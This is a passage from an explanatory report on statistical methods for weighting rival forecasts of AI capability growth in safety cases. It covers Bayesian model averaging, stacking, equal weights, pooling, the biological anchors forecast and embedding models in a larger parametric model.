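More data don't remove the factor of ten. Steel stresses that the weights remain sensitive to priors as the sample grows, unlike the parameter estimates within a model. A factor of ten would hardly matter if the evidence favoured one model by a million to one, but a trend fitted to a couple of dozen AI systems provides far weaker evidence than that. One remedy is to use some of the data to narrow the priors and calculate the weights from the rest. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, considers one such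 scheme more robust to vague priors, though with so few systems there is little data to spare. At the least, the developer should publish the priors and show how the combined figure changes when they are widened or narrowed. The priors that AI coding assistants picked for Moss matter less for leave-one-out scores than they would for marginal likelihoods.

### Near-duplicate models

The weights also depend on how the forecasters divide the possibilities into models. Giving every model the same prior weight is a natural default, and for the three trend models it makes the chance of crossing 24 percent before any new data. If a colleague adds a second accelerating model that differs from the first only in a technical detail, four equal weights raise the chance to 33 percent. Adding a second plateau model instead would lower it to 18.5 percent. In both cases the forecast changes even though nothing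 about AI has changed. New test results won't correct this distortion, because near-identical models have near-identical marginal likelihoods, so the pair keeps its extra combined weight.

Moss's four growth curves have a mild form of this problem. Equal weights would put half the prior probability on acceleration only because Moss tried two versions of it.

The obvious fix is to set a weight for each *kind* of growth and divide it among the versions, so that two accelerating models get 0.15 each instead of 0.3 each. This works if the forecasters agree on which models are versions of the same thing, but that can be hard because two curves may be nearly identical over six months and far apart over five years. Published AI forecasts are harder to group because many use the same METR data and borrow from each other's methods. According to Yao, Bayesian model averaging often performs disastrously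 when the list contains many similar weak models, while stacking, which sets weights by predictive success, is immune to duplicates.

### When every model is false

When none of the models is true, the weight usually gathers on the single model closest to the truth as data accumulate, as Yao and colleagues explain, rather than settling on the blend that predicts best. Closeness here is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which the log probability a model gives the data falls short of the log probability under the true process.

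Minka illustrates this with points on a plane and three overlapping circles, where a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of the circles. Each circle alone is an imperfect classification rule, but an equally weighted vote of the three is always right. Bayesian model averaging instead shifts weight toward the circle that happens to fit slightly better than the others, so its accuracy falls with more data. Minka notes that if one rule had an error rate of 20 percent and another 19.99 percent, the method would eventually put all its weight on the latter.

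Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, give an even simpler case. A coin is fair, but the only candidate models put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. The two are equally wrong, and an equal blend would give exactly the right chance for the next toss. But each head multiplies the posterior odds in favour of the 0.6 model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. With 510 heads in 1,000 tosses, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the odds are more than 3,000 to 1. As tosses accumulate, the method becomes almost certain of one model or the other, and chance determines which. After 1,000 tosses, both models keep more than 1 percent of the weight only if the number of heads falls between 495 and 505, which happens about 27 percent of the time. After a million tosses, both keep that much less than 1 percent of the time.

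When one model is only slightly more accurate than another, Bayesian model averaging can need many observations to favor it reliably. Suppose two models put a fair coin's chance of heads at 0.42 and 0.6. The first is closer to the truth and will eventually get nearly all the weight, but in about 15 percent of runs of 1,000 tosses, the second has more than 99 percent of it. The chance of such a mistake stays above 1 percent until there are more than 11,600 tosses. Yang and Zhu write that the method "may become overconfident before it becomes reliable", and they found that this happens when the models err in opposite directions but not when both err in the same direction.

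Trend models can easily err in opposite directions. Suppose doubling times are shrinking, but at half the rate the accelerating model assumes. The steady exponential will then forecast too little growth and the accelerating model too much. As evidence accumulates, a random run of strong or weak releases could push nearly all the weight to one model. The combined chance of crossing would then be about 60 percent or about 10 percent, when the true chance lies in between.

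None of this makes selecting a single model a better policy. Steel cites an argument by the statistician Edward George that averaging can improve on a single selected model even when every model on the list is wrong, because mixtures can approximate processes that no model on the list can match. The argument is most plausible while several models have substantial weight, because once one model has 99 percent of the weight, averaging and selection give practically the same forecast.

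### Overconfident weights in practice

Biologists who use the method to reconstruct evolutionary trees are used to seeing implausibly high probabilities. Yang and Zhu report that the first such analysis, of five species of great apes, gave one tree a probability of 0.9999 from a modest amount of genetic data. Researchers now commonly print a branch's probability only when it is below 100 percent, because most branches get 100 percent. Yet different models, or different samples of species, sometimes produce conflicting trees with extremely high probabilities.

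Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, tested this in economics, using a well-known model of the economy by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters and eight restricted variants of it. In the original data, one variant had a posterior probability of 0.99, and the base model, which Smets and Wouters had continued to use, had a probability of 0.01. Oelrich and colleagues then redrew the data 1,000 times in blocks, to imitate the different histories that the same economy might have produced, and recalculated the probabilities. In 35 percent of the redrawn datasets, one model had a probability above 0.99, but which model it was varied among five.

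To find the causes, Oelrich and colleagues calculated how much the logarithm of the Bayes factor varies from one dataset to another. For two linear regressions that assume the same known amount of noise, the result is

variance = r × d + r² × f / 2

Here d is the squared distance between the two models' best approximations to the truth, in units of the assumed noise variance. The term f is the flexibility that the models don't share, and r is the true noise variance divided by the assumed variance. The weights are therefore least trustworthy when the models' best approximations are far apart, when the models are flexible in different ways, or when the assumed noise variance is too low.

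The distance d is probably small for rival AI trends now, because their curves are close together over the past. This keeps the weights from becoming falsely certain for now, but d will grow as the forecasts separate. Oelrich and colleagues warn in particular against using a few widely spaced models to cover a wide range of possibilities, and the plateau, steady and accelerating models fit that description fairly well.

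The noise ratio r is a more immediate worry. Nguyen and Fithian showed that repeated attempts at the same task are not independent evidence. An evaluation model that treats them as independent underestimates the variation, so its r is above 1 and its weights will tend to be too extreme.

Moss's scores give an idea of how extreme the weights can be. Yao and colleagues describe a variant of the method that replaces the logarithm of the marginal likelihood with a leave-one-out score like the one Moss used. Under this variant, the 6-point gap among the four growth curves gives odds of about 400 to 1, and the 3-point gap on the longer series gives odds of about 20 to 1. These scores are weak evidence about the shape of growth, so even odds of 20 to 1 would be a poor reason to dismiss a growth curve.

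### Adding a catch-all hypothesis

A defender of Bayesian model averaging can reply that the developer can add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", and give it some of the prior weight. In the running example, it could get 0.1, and the three named models would share the remaining 0.9 in their original proportions. This at least records the possibility that the forecasters missed something.

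Bayes' rule then requires a marginal likelihood for the catch-all, which is an average over every model nobody has thought of, weighted by how plausible each one is. No one can calculate it. If the named models have marginal likelihoods of 1, 2 and 3, a value of 1 for the catch-all gives it a posterior weight of about 5 percent, and a value of 10 gives it about 35 percent. The catch-all also needs its own forecast of the chance of crossing, which could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The combined chance therefore lies between 29 and 34 percent if the catch-all's weight is 5 percent, and between 20 and 55 percent if its weight is 35 percent.

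A very flexible curve with wide priors could serve as a stand-in, but it would be one more named model with its own assumptions about which futures are likely, and its wide priors would lower its weight even if the truth were something unexpected. Similarly, Yao argues that an analyst who could build a useful, trusted reference model for judging the others would probably not need to average.

A more honest approach is to leave the catch-all out of the calculation and make the result conditional. The developer in the example could state that the chance of crossing is about 31 percent *if* one of the three models is right, and argue separately for how likely that is. If the developer gave that condition a probability of 0.9 given all the evidence, the overall chance would lie between about 28 percent and 38 percent, reaching the upper figure only if every unforeseen possibility leads to a crossing.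 The developer would have to defend the 0.9 in the safety case as a judgement.

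## Weighting rival models when none of them is true

Stacking combines models in the proportions that would have predicted the data best. It does not estimate how probable each model is, so none of the models on the list has to be true. Statisticians have used it since the 1990s to average point estimates, and Yao and colleagues extended it to full probability distributions, which a safety case needs.

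### How stacking sets the weights

The analyst takes one observation yᵢ out of the data, fits each model to the rest, and records the probability that each fitted model gives to the missing observation. After doing this for every observation, the analyst chooses the weights wₖ that maximise

Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

where y₋ᵢ is the data without yᵢ, no weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. The sum over models is inside the logarithm, so the score belongs to the blend. A mediocre model can earn weight by doing well on the observations that the others predict badly. Bayesian model averaging instead scores each model alone, which is why one model tends to end up with nearly all the weight.

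In the earlier example of a fair coin and two models that put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6, stacking picks the weights that make the blended chance match the observed frequency. With 510 heads in 1,000 tosses, those weights are 0.45 and 0.55. With more tosses, the weights settle near one half each.

Yao and colleagues ran a similar test with data drawn from a bell curve centred on 3.4. The eight candidate models were curves of the same width, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Bayesian model averaging converged on the curve centred on 3. Stacking kept a blend of curves, which predicted new data better except when there were extremely few observations.

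Even the best blend may have the wrong shape. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) notes, as Yao and colleagues had acknowledged, that a weighted average of forecasts cannot reproduce every possible true distribution. Suppose growth in the running example is really halfway between the steady and accelerating models, at 1.75 expected doublings in six months, with the same standard deviation of half a doubling. The true chance of passing a threshold two doublings away is 31 percent, and an equal blend of the two models comes close at 35 percent. For a threshold three doublings away, the true chance is 0.6 percent, but the blend gives 1.8 percent, three times the true chance.

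Small samples are a bigger problem for AI forecasts. After 25 tosses of the fair coin, stacking puts all the weight on one of the two models if the share of heads is at most 0.4 or at least 0.6, which happens about 42 percent of the time. METR's trend rests on about 25 AI systems. Yao and colleagues also found that leave-one-out scores estimate predictive accuracy poorly when there are fewer than five observations per parameter. By that rule of thumb, a saturating growth curve with four parameters needs at least 20 systems.

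### The error in a predictive score

Setting each weight in proportion to e raised to the power of the model's total score is simpler than optimising the weights, but it ignores the uncertainty in the score, which is estimated from a limited sample. This method turned the 6-point gap in Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* into odds of about 400 to 1.

If the 6-point gap had a standard error of 6 points, for example, averaging the weights over a bell-shaped error would reduce the odds from 400 to 1 to about 5 to 1. Yao and colleagues recommend a correction of this kind that repeatedly assigns random weights to the observations, recalculates the model weights each time and averages the results. In their simulations, where no model was true, this beat the uncorrected formula but did worse than stacking.

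The correction needs a good estimate of the error, which is hard to get because each observation helps to fit the models that predict all the others, so the terms in the score are not independent. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, show that the usual standard error for a difference in scores is often too small. They find problems when the models make similar predictions, when the data contain outliers that the models don't allow for, and when there are few observations. At least two of these cases apply to Moss's four curves, which predicted the test results almost identically and describe the progress of only a couple of dozen systems. More data may not solve the problem of similar predictions, because in some settings the error distribution stays distorted however large the sample gets.

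Scores also contain computing error. Refitting a model each time an observation is left out takes a lot of computing, so analysts usually fit it once and reweight random draws of its parameters to imitate each refit. Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, tested several such methods on 37 combinations of models and data sets, running each 100 times. They conclude that analysts can trust the standard shortcut only when its diagnostic passes for every observation. The shortcut often fails when analysts leave out a whole group of observations at once, because removing a group can change the fit a lot. Growth curves face this problem because testing one properly means leaving out all of an AI system's results together.

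A data science student who replied to Moss's post has tried stacking on METR's data. Moss had wanted to fit a bent line but skipped it to save computing time. The student fitted one and found a bend in early 2024, after which the line was more than seven times as steep. When the student combined it with a straight line, stacking gave the bent line 64 percent of the weight. The student called this a lean and not a clear win, because the two lines fitted almost equally well. That caution seems right, because the 64 percent is the bent line's share of the best-scoring blend, not the probability that the trend bent. When two models make nearly the same predictions, many other splits score almost as well.

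### Prediction inside and outside the observed range

Sivula and colleagues define predictive accuracy as accuracy on new data from the same process that produced the old data, and they don't consider cases where the process changes. A safety case applies a trend model to systems that don't exist yet, and developers may train those systems in new ways.

Leave-one-out scores are especially lenient here. If the analyst removes one system from the middle of METR's series, the models only have to fill the gap between the systems released before and after it. A flexible curve can do this well and still be badly wrong beyond the last data point, where no data constrain it.

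A stricter test leaves out the newest systems and scores forecasts made six months ahead from a series of cut-off dates. But three years of results contain only six non-overlapping six-month periods, and even 25 coin tosses were too few to give stable weights.

Past data cannot separate models whose predictions have not yet differed. Suppose the plateau model in the running example matches the steady exponential up to today and levels off from next month. The two models then have identical records, so they tie under every scoring rule. A developer who wants to favour one of them needs evidence about causes, such as whether the computing power behind recent growth is about to run short. Past scores are more useful for ruling models out. The simple sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data failed within weeks, and a developer would need a good reason to give it any weight now.

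### The case for equal weights

If the data are not enough to determine the weights, a developer could weight all the models equally. Economists have often found that a simple average of forecasts is more accurate than an average with supposedly optimal weights, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle.

Part of the explanation is that estimating weights adds error. Suppose two unbiased models make independent errors, with a variance of 1 for one model and 1.5 for the other. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give the combined forecast a variance of 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625, so the best weights reduce the variance by only 4 percent. If the analyst has to estimate the weights, a standard error of 0.1 is enough to cancel that reduction.

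The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined short-term forecasts from many research teams, faced the same choice. For much of the pandemic, it used a median that counted every team equally. An occasional extreme forecast has little effect on a median, and the teams' relative accuracy kept changing, which made past performance an unreliable basis for weights. But the hub could check its forecasts within weeks, and it had far more of them than anyone has for AI capabilities.

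Equal weights can also do badly. In *Optimal Designs for Model Averaging in non-nested Models*, Alhorn, Dette and Schorning (2019) simulated trials of an anti-anxiety drug and estimated the dose that gives 40 percent of the maximum effect. They averaged three candidate dose-response curves, weighting them either equally or by how well each one fitted. They tested one set of curves with similar shapes and another with more varied shapes, at sample sizes of 50, 100 and 250, and ran 1,000 simulated trials for each case. The table shows how often equal weights had the smaller mean squared error.

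| Candidate curves | True curve on the list | True curve missing |
|---|---|---|
| Similar shapes | 7 of 9 cases | 0 of 3 cases |
| Different shapes | 1 of 9 cases | 2 of 3 cases |

How well equal weights work seems to depend more on how many candidates can come close to the truth than on whether a true model is on the list. The top row alone might suggest that equal weights work only if a true model is on the list, but the bottom row shows nearly the opposite. When the missing curve was an exponential, only one of the three similar candidates could match it, so equal weights gave two-thirds of the influence to the two that couldn't. When the missing curve was a quadratic, two of the three varied candidates could match it closely.

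Alhorn and colleagues show that sample size matters too, because the bias from fixed weights stays the same as data accumulate, while the random error shrinks. In one case with varied curves and 250 observations, equal weights had a mean squared error of 525, compared with 49 for fitted weights.

The three trend models in the running example have different shapes, and there is very little data to distinguish them, so neither policy has a clear advantage. Equal weights are also sensitive to near-duplicate models, so a developer who uses them avoids estimating weights but still has to decide which models to include.

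### Linear and logarithmic pools

Every combined forecast so far has been a linear pool, a weighted average of probabilities. A logarithmic pool instead averages log odds, where the odds are p / (1 − p), and converts the result back to a probability. In the running example, the linear pool with the starting weights gave a 23.4 percent chance of crossing. The logarithmic pool has log odds of 0.2 × (−3.89) + 0.5 × (−2.20) + 0.3 × 0.41, or −1.76, which is a probability of 14.7 percent.

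If the developer had promised to act on a risk of 20 percent or more, the choice of pool would decide the matter.

Epoch AI, a research group, used both pools in a review of forecasts of transformative AI. It used a linear pool for explicit models because each model gives the probability of an event if its assumptions hold. The overall probability is then the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by the chance that the model's assumptions hold. Epoch pooled judgement-based forecasts by taking the weighted geometric mean of their odds, which is the same as a logarithmic pool, because each forecast already reflects everything the forecaster knows, including other people's models.

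By that reasoning, the developer should use the linear pool, because the 60 percent is the chance of crossing if growth accelerates, not someone's overall view. If three forecasters had each studied all three models and then arrived at 2, 10 and 60 percent, the logarithmic pool would be easier to defend.

The justification for the linear pool depends on exactly one set of assumptions being true, as in Bayesian model averaging. A developer who used stacking would also get a linear pool, but would justify it by its predictive record. The logarithmic pool does not require one forecaster to be right and the others wrong, but it treats very confident forecasts as very informative. If the plateau model's chance of crossing fell from 2 percent to 0.01 percent, the linear pool would barely change, ending at 23.0 percent, but the logarithmic pool would drop to 5.6 percent. If the plateau model's chance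 fell to zero, the logarithmic pool would be zero too, whatever the other models predicted. This is a serious drawback in a safety case, because one overconfident model could make the risk appear to be zero.

Splitting a forecast into parts can also change the result of the logarithmic pool. Suppose the six-month chances of 2, 10 and 60 percent consist of 1, 3 and 20 percent for the first three months and 1, 7 and 40 percent for the last three. Pooling each period separately gives 4.4 and 8.8 percent, which add up to 13.3 percent, whereas pooling the six-month chances directly gives 14.7 percent. The linear pool gives 23.4 percent either way. A developer who prefers the logarithmic pool should therefore decide whether and how to split the forecast before seeing the results.

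### Weights set by judgement: the biological anchors

Forecasters with too little data to estimate weights often set them by judgement. The best-known example in AI is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra estimated when developers could afford the computation needed to train a transformative model, meaning one with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Cotra used six rival hypotheses, based on the human brain and its evolution, to estimate how many operations a transformative model would need. The table draws on Cotra's report and a summary by Epoch AI, and groups three of the hypotheses together.

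| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5 percent |
| Neural network (three versions) | A brain-sized network, trained much as developers train networks now | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ | 65 percent in total |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10 percent |
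| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10 percent |
| None of these | Every anchor is far too low | Not stated | 10 percent |

The neural network versions differ in their "effective horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. The last row is a catch-all hypothesis like those in the previous section, but it covers errors in only one direction.

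Cotra then projected when that much computation would become affordable, based on falling prices, rising budgets and algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for a given result. The combined forecast put the chance of transformative AI at 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

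Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits the report with anticipating that computing power would drive progress and with more or less predicting the boom in data centres. But the report's median looks about 20 years too late. By February 2026, most estimates for artificial general intelligence ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022.

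According to Alexander, the weights on the anchors hardly affected the result. The high and low anchors roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the estimate. Critics from 2020 on had mostly attacked the anchors themselves. The evolution anchor is easy to criticize because it treats the average ancestor as a nematode worm.

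The largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, an assumption that all the anchors shared. Cotra had assumed about 30 percent a year, but the actual rate was about 200 percent. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she expected effective computation (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

Simple arithmetic shows why this mattered so much more than the anchors. Alexander describes the distance to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude, meaning a factor of 10¹². At a constant 3.6-fold a year that takes about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes about 12. Raising or lowering the requirement by a factor of ten, at the slower rate, changes the date by less than two years. (Cotra's own model was more complicated, with growth that slowed over time.)

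Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her estimate came mostly from one study of image recognition, and she adjusted it towards slower progress because she expected a transformative task to be harder to optimise for. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and the image task was an easy one. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had criticised the report for entering key quantities like this one as single values instead of ranges, which made the forecast overconfident. The report spread its uncertainty across the anchors, where it made little difference, and allowed too little uncertainty about the trend in algorithmic progress.

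Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had a more basic objection. He did not trust the anchors at all, and he expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. If the anchors have no real connection to what AI needs, averaging them doesn't create one. Alexander replies that no such approach had appeared by early 2026 and that the average anchor had turned out reasonable, although he grants that this could have been luck. One outcome can't settle whether it was. But the same anchors with corrected growth rates give a much earlier date, so the forecast's failure is not evidence for Yudkowsky's objection to them. Alexander cites John Crox's 2025 recalculation of a later version of the model, which moved its date from 2043 to 2030.

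A developer can make the same mistake with trend models. All three models in the running example start from the same estimate of the newest system's time horizon. Each allows for some error in that estimate, but suppose the tests missed part of the system's ability and the true horizon was about 40 percent higher. The threshold would then be 1.5 doublings away instead of 2, and the chance of crossing it would rise from 23 percent to about 51 percent with the same weights. To get that figure by reweighting only the steady and accelerating models, the developer would have to give the accelerating model more than 80 percent of the weight. A safety case that tests different weights should therefore also test different values for whatever the models share.

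### Epoch AI's review of whole timelines models

In Epoch's review, eight staff members used their judgement to weight five complete models of when transformative AI would arrive, including Cotra's. Each person estimated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. Epoch scaled the answers to add up to 1 and averaged them across the eight people.

Cotra's model got an average weight of 0.50. A model by Tom Davidson, which estimated the chance of success from the length and effort of past AI research, got 0.28, and the other three shared the rest. The linear pool had a median of 2089. Epoch also asked the same people to weight five judgement-based forecasts, including a survey of AI researchers and a forecast by the forecasting team Samotsvety. The pool of those forecasts had a median of 2045. The forecasts did not all define the event in the same way, so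 Epoch advised readers to treat both dates with caution.

The averages conceal large disagreements about the models. One person gave Cotra's model a weight of 0.83 and another 0.14. Applying their weights to the published forecasts gives a chance of transformative AI by 2050 of about 41 percent for the first person and 16 percent for the second. Epoch reported that the choice of pooling method affected the models' combined forecast more than the weights did.

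Scaling the weights to add up to 1 also hid any doubt a staff member had about the list as a whole. No set of weights could have put the linear pool's median before 2050, because none of the five models gave more than a 47 percent chance by then.

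## Embedding rival models in a larger model

Bayesian model averaging, stacking and pooling all keep the rival models separate and mix their forecasts. Embedding, which statisticians call continuous model expansion, replaces them with a single larger model that has an extra parameter whose value distinguishes the rivals. The analyst puts a prior on this parameter and estimates it from the data, so the estimate can fall between the rivals if capability growth does.

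### From a list of models to a parameter

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, presents expansion as a compromise between relying on a single model and spreading belief over every possible one. There are far too many possible models to do the latter. Ten yes-or-no results can come in 1,024 different sequences, so a fully general model of them needs 1,023 free probabilities. Draper recommends starting from one reasonable model and extending it where its assumptions are most in doubt.

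One of his examples concerns Charles Darwin's measurements of self-fertilised and cross-fertilised plants. Ronald Fisher had assumed that the differences in height followed a bell curve. In 1962 George Box and George Tiao replaced that assumption with a family of symmetric curves whose shape depends on a parameter α. The curve is flat at α = −1, a bell curve at 0 and sharply peaked at 1. Fisher's analysis is equivalent to using a prior with all its weight on α = 0.

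For data D and a future outcome y, the forecast from the larger model is

p(y | D) = ∫ p(y | α, D) p(α | D) dα

where p(α | D) is proportional to p(α) × p(D | α). If the prior sits only on separate points, the integral becomes a sum, p(D | α) at each point is that model's marginal likelihood, and the formula is Bayesian model averaging. Discrete weighting is therefore the special case of expansion in which the prior gives no probability to anything between the rivals.

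The fair coin from the earlier sections shows how the gaps can mislead an analyst. After 510 heads in 1,000 tosses, Bayesian model averaging put nearly all the probability on a wrong model. With the same data, an analyst who lets the chance of heads take any value gets an estimate of 0.51 with a standard error of 0.016.

A list of models does no such harm if there are no wide gaps between them. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The holes in my philosophy of Bayesian data analysis* (2011), considers an unknown quantity measured ten times with a noise of about 10. Restricting the quantity to whole numbers hardly changes the inference, yet it formally turns one model into a list of models, and Gelman dislikes averaging over lists. He calls this a hole in his own philosophy. David Spiegelhalter, commenting on Draper's paper, suggested that the spacing between models should depend on the amount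 of data. A few quite distinct models are enough for a small sample, but a large sample needs much finer gradations.

### A toy model of accelerating growth

Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes T months, and each later doubling takes d times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

t = T(1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹) = T(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

When d is 1, every doubling takes T months and growth is exponential. When d is below 1, each doubling takes d times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, T/(1 − d). If T is four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months when d is 0.92 and about 27 months when d is 0.85.

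Solving for n gives the horizon H after t months, starting from H₀:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − (1 − d)t/T)^(ln 2 / ln d)

METR fitted a straight line, a hyperbola and an exponential as three separate models, but this formula covers all three with different values of d. At d = 2 the exponent is 1, and the horizon rises in a straight line. At d = 0.5 the exponent is −1, and the curve is a hyperbola. As d approaches 1, the formula approaches the exponential.

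The table shows how many times longer the horizon becomes when T is four months.

| d | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 34 | 130 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| 0.92 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 230 | 39,000 |
| 0.85 | 3.0 | 12.8 | 18,000 | Infinite |

The last doublings before the horizon becomes infinite would take minutes and then seconds, which is too fast for models to be trained and released. Long-range forecasts that use the formula should therefore include a minimum doubling time. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) has a growth parameter similar to d, but applies it to effective compute rather than calendar time.

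### A prior on d in place of two weights

Suppose two forecasters disagree about when the horizon will have doubled ten times, a roughly thousandfold increase. With T at four months, steady growth reaches that point in month 40, and accelerating growth with d at 0.85 reaches it in month 21. Equal weights on these two curves give a 50 percent chance of each date and no chance of any other.

If we replace the two weights with a bell-shaped prior on d with the same mean (0.925) and standard deviation (0.075), the tenth doubling has a 16 percent chance of coming before month 21, a 68 percent chance of coming between months 21 and 40, and a 16 percent chance of coming later. The chance that it has happened by month 24 falls from 50 percent to 27 percent, while the chance by month 36 rises from 50 percent to 75 percent.

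Forecasters who think exactly steady growth deserves special treatment can put half of the prior on d = 1 and spread the other half over a range. As with any vague prior, though, a wider range makes the data seem to support d = 1 more strongly.

A wide prior on d isn't neutral, even without a special point. If d is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1.5, there is a one-in-six chance that the horizon will become infinite within a year. Few forecasters who chose this distribution to express ignorance would accept that probability.

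### Rivals that do not nest

Growth with d above 1 slows but never stops, so the plateau model in the running example needs a second parameter. The sigmoid in *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), the first version of the paper by Ge and colleagues, has a parameter for its ceiling and approaches an exponential as that ceiling rises without limit. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) describes a more flexible model of human learning, with one form that covers accelerating, slowing, plateauing and declining growth. This form can't represent growth that changes direction, and the paper warns that using it requires care about degrees of freedom, roughly the number of quantities an analyst estimates from the data.

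Other rivals have no natural path between them. Kamary, Mengersen and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian hypothesis testing as a mixture estimation model*, combine any two models f₁ and f₂ by assuming that each observation may come from either one:

p(y) = α f₁(y) + (1 − α) f₂(y)

In a mixture of two rival models, α is the share of observations that come from the first model, so the rivals are the cases α = 1 and α = 0. Kamary and colleagues stress that α does not represent the probability that the first model is true. If one model generated all the data, the estimate of α moves towards 1 (for the first model) or 0 (for the second) as data accumulate.

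The mixture needs no prior weights on the models, only a prior on α. If the rival models share parameters with a common meaning, it also works with infinitely wide priors on those parameters, which usually leave a Bayes factor undefined. Kamary and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves that have variances of 1 and 2 but the same unknown centre, so a single flat prior on the centre serves both.

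For the two coin models, the most likely value of α after 510 heads in 1,000 tosses is 0.45, the same weight that stacking gives. When the rivals have no free parameters, the mixture and stacking maximise the same expression. The mixture also gives a range of uncertainty for α, and it fits any free parameters in the rivals together with α.

For trends, however, the forecast depends on whether the model changes from one observation to the next or holds throughout. Suppose a slow month adds 0.2 doublings, a fast month adds 0.4, and a threshold lies just over two doublings away. If either the slow or the fast trend holds for all six months, with equal odds, the chance of crossing is 50 percent. If each month is independently slow or fast, again with equal odds, crossing takes at least five fast months, and the chance is 11 percent. A safety case that assumed the months were independent when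 a single trend held throughout would greatly understate the risk.

Kamary and colleagues also mention a geometric mixture, which raises the two probability curves to the powers α and 1 − α and multiplies them instead of adding them. This solves the problem in the previous section, where growth was halfway between the steady and accelerating models and an equal blend tripled the estimated chance of passing a distant threshold. At α = 0.5, the geometric mixture of those two bell curves is a bell curve centred halfway between them, which matches the actual growth. For most other models, though, the product needs rescaling so that its probabilities add up to 1, and the scaling factor is often intractable, meaning that the computation it requires grows too fast to be practical.

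### A hidden capability behind several measures

Rival forecasts may track different tests, in which case neither can be a special case of the other. A larger model can instead treat each test as a noisy measure of one hidden capability and model the trend in that capability. *BRIDGE* (2026) applies this approach to measurement, fitting a single item response model to AI results from several benchmarks to estimate the difficulty of every task on a common scale. Difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people take, so an analyst can estimate that time even for tasks nobody has timed. The resulting 50 percent horizon doubles about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven.

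The straight line is itself an assumption that a larger model can relax. Nguyen and Fithian write the log odds of success for AI system j on a task of length t as

αⱼ − β f(log₂ t)

where αⱼ is the system's ability and f is their spline. If f is a straight line, this is METR's shared-slope curve. Their item response version adds a random difficulty for each task and task family and a correlation between repeated attempts, and setting these to zero recovers the spline alone. The flat stretch they found between 2 and 30 minutes is a result that a model with a fixed straight line could not have produced.

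Tying the hidden capability to human time makes it harder to combine many benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian note that the Epoch Capabilities Index can combine them because it is not tied to any outside scale, but that this makes its units harder to interpret. Using a single hidden capability also implies that all the measures move together. METR's much shorter horizons for visual computer use are consistent with this, because one test can be consistently harder than another. But if those horizons grew at a persistently different rate from the others, the larger model would need more than one hidden capability.

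### Intermediate values and a common outcome

Embedding rival models in a larger model makes sense only if the parameter values between the rivals are also meaningful. The parameter d meets this condition because a doubling time that shrinks by 4 percent is as meaningful as one that shrinks by 8 percent. A parameter running from "the developer has a stronger unreleased model" to "the developer has none" would have no meaningful values in between.

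The rival models must also describe the same quantity. Draper points out that Box and Tiao could use only symmetric curves, because the "centre" of a lopsided curve could mean several things. He considers forecasting easier in this respect, since a future observation means the same thing in every model. AI forecasts often lack that advantage because they predict time horizons, which nobody observes directly. The typical and marginal 80 percent horizons in Moss's analysis differ by a factor of about ten, so a model that moved from one to the other would change which quantity it was estimating as well as the estimate. A developer can avoid this by forecasting something testers will record, such as the number of tasks a system passes in a named test suite.

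Even when rival models share a common outcome, they may not work together as parts of a larger model. In *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging* (2011), Gelman warns that a "super-model" is only worth having if its parts fit together. Otherwise it can be as sensitive to vague priors as Bayesian model averaging is.

### When the data cannot identify the new parameter

A parameter is identifiable if the data could in principle determine its value. Some failures of identifiability are harmless. Nguyen and Fithian could stretch or shift their difficulty scale and adjust the other parameters to match without changing any prediction, so they fix the two ends of the scale by convention. The ceiling of a sigmoid is a more serious case, because far below the ceiling, doubling it and moving the inflection point later barely changes the curve. Even when the horizon has reached a tenth of the ceiling,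 the sigmoid is only 10 percent below the exponential it started out following.

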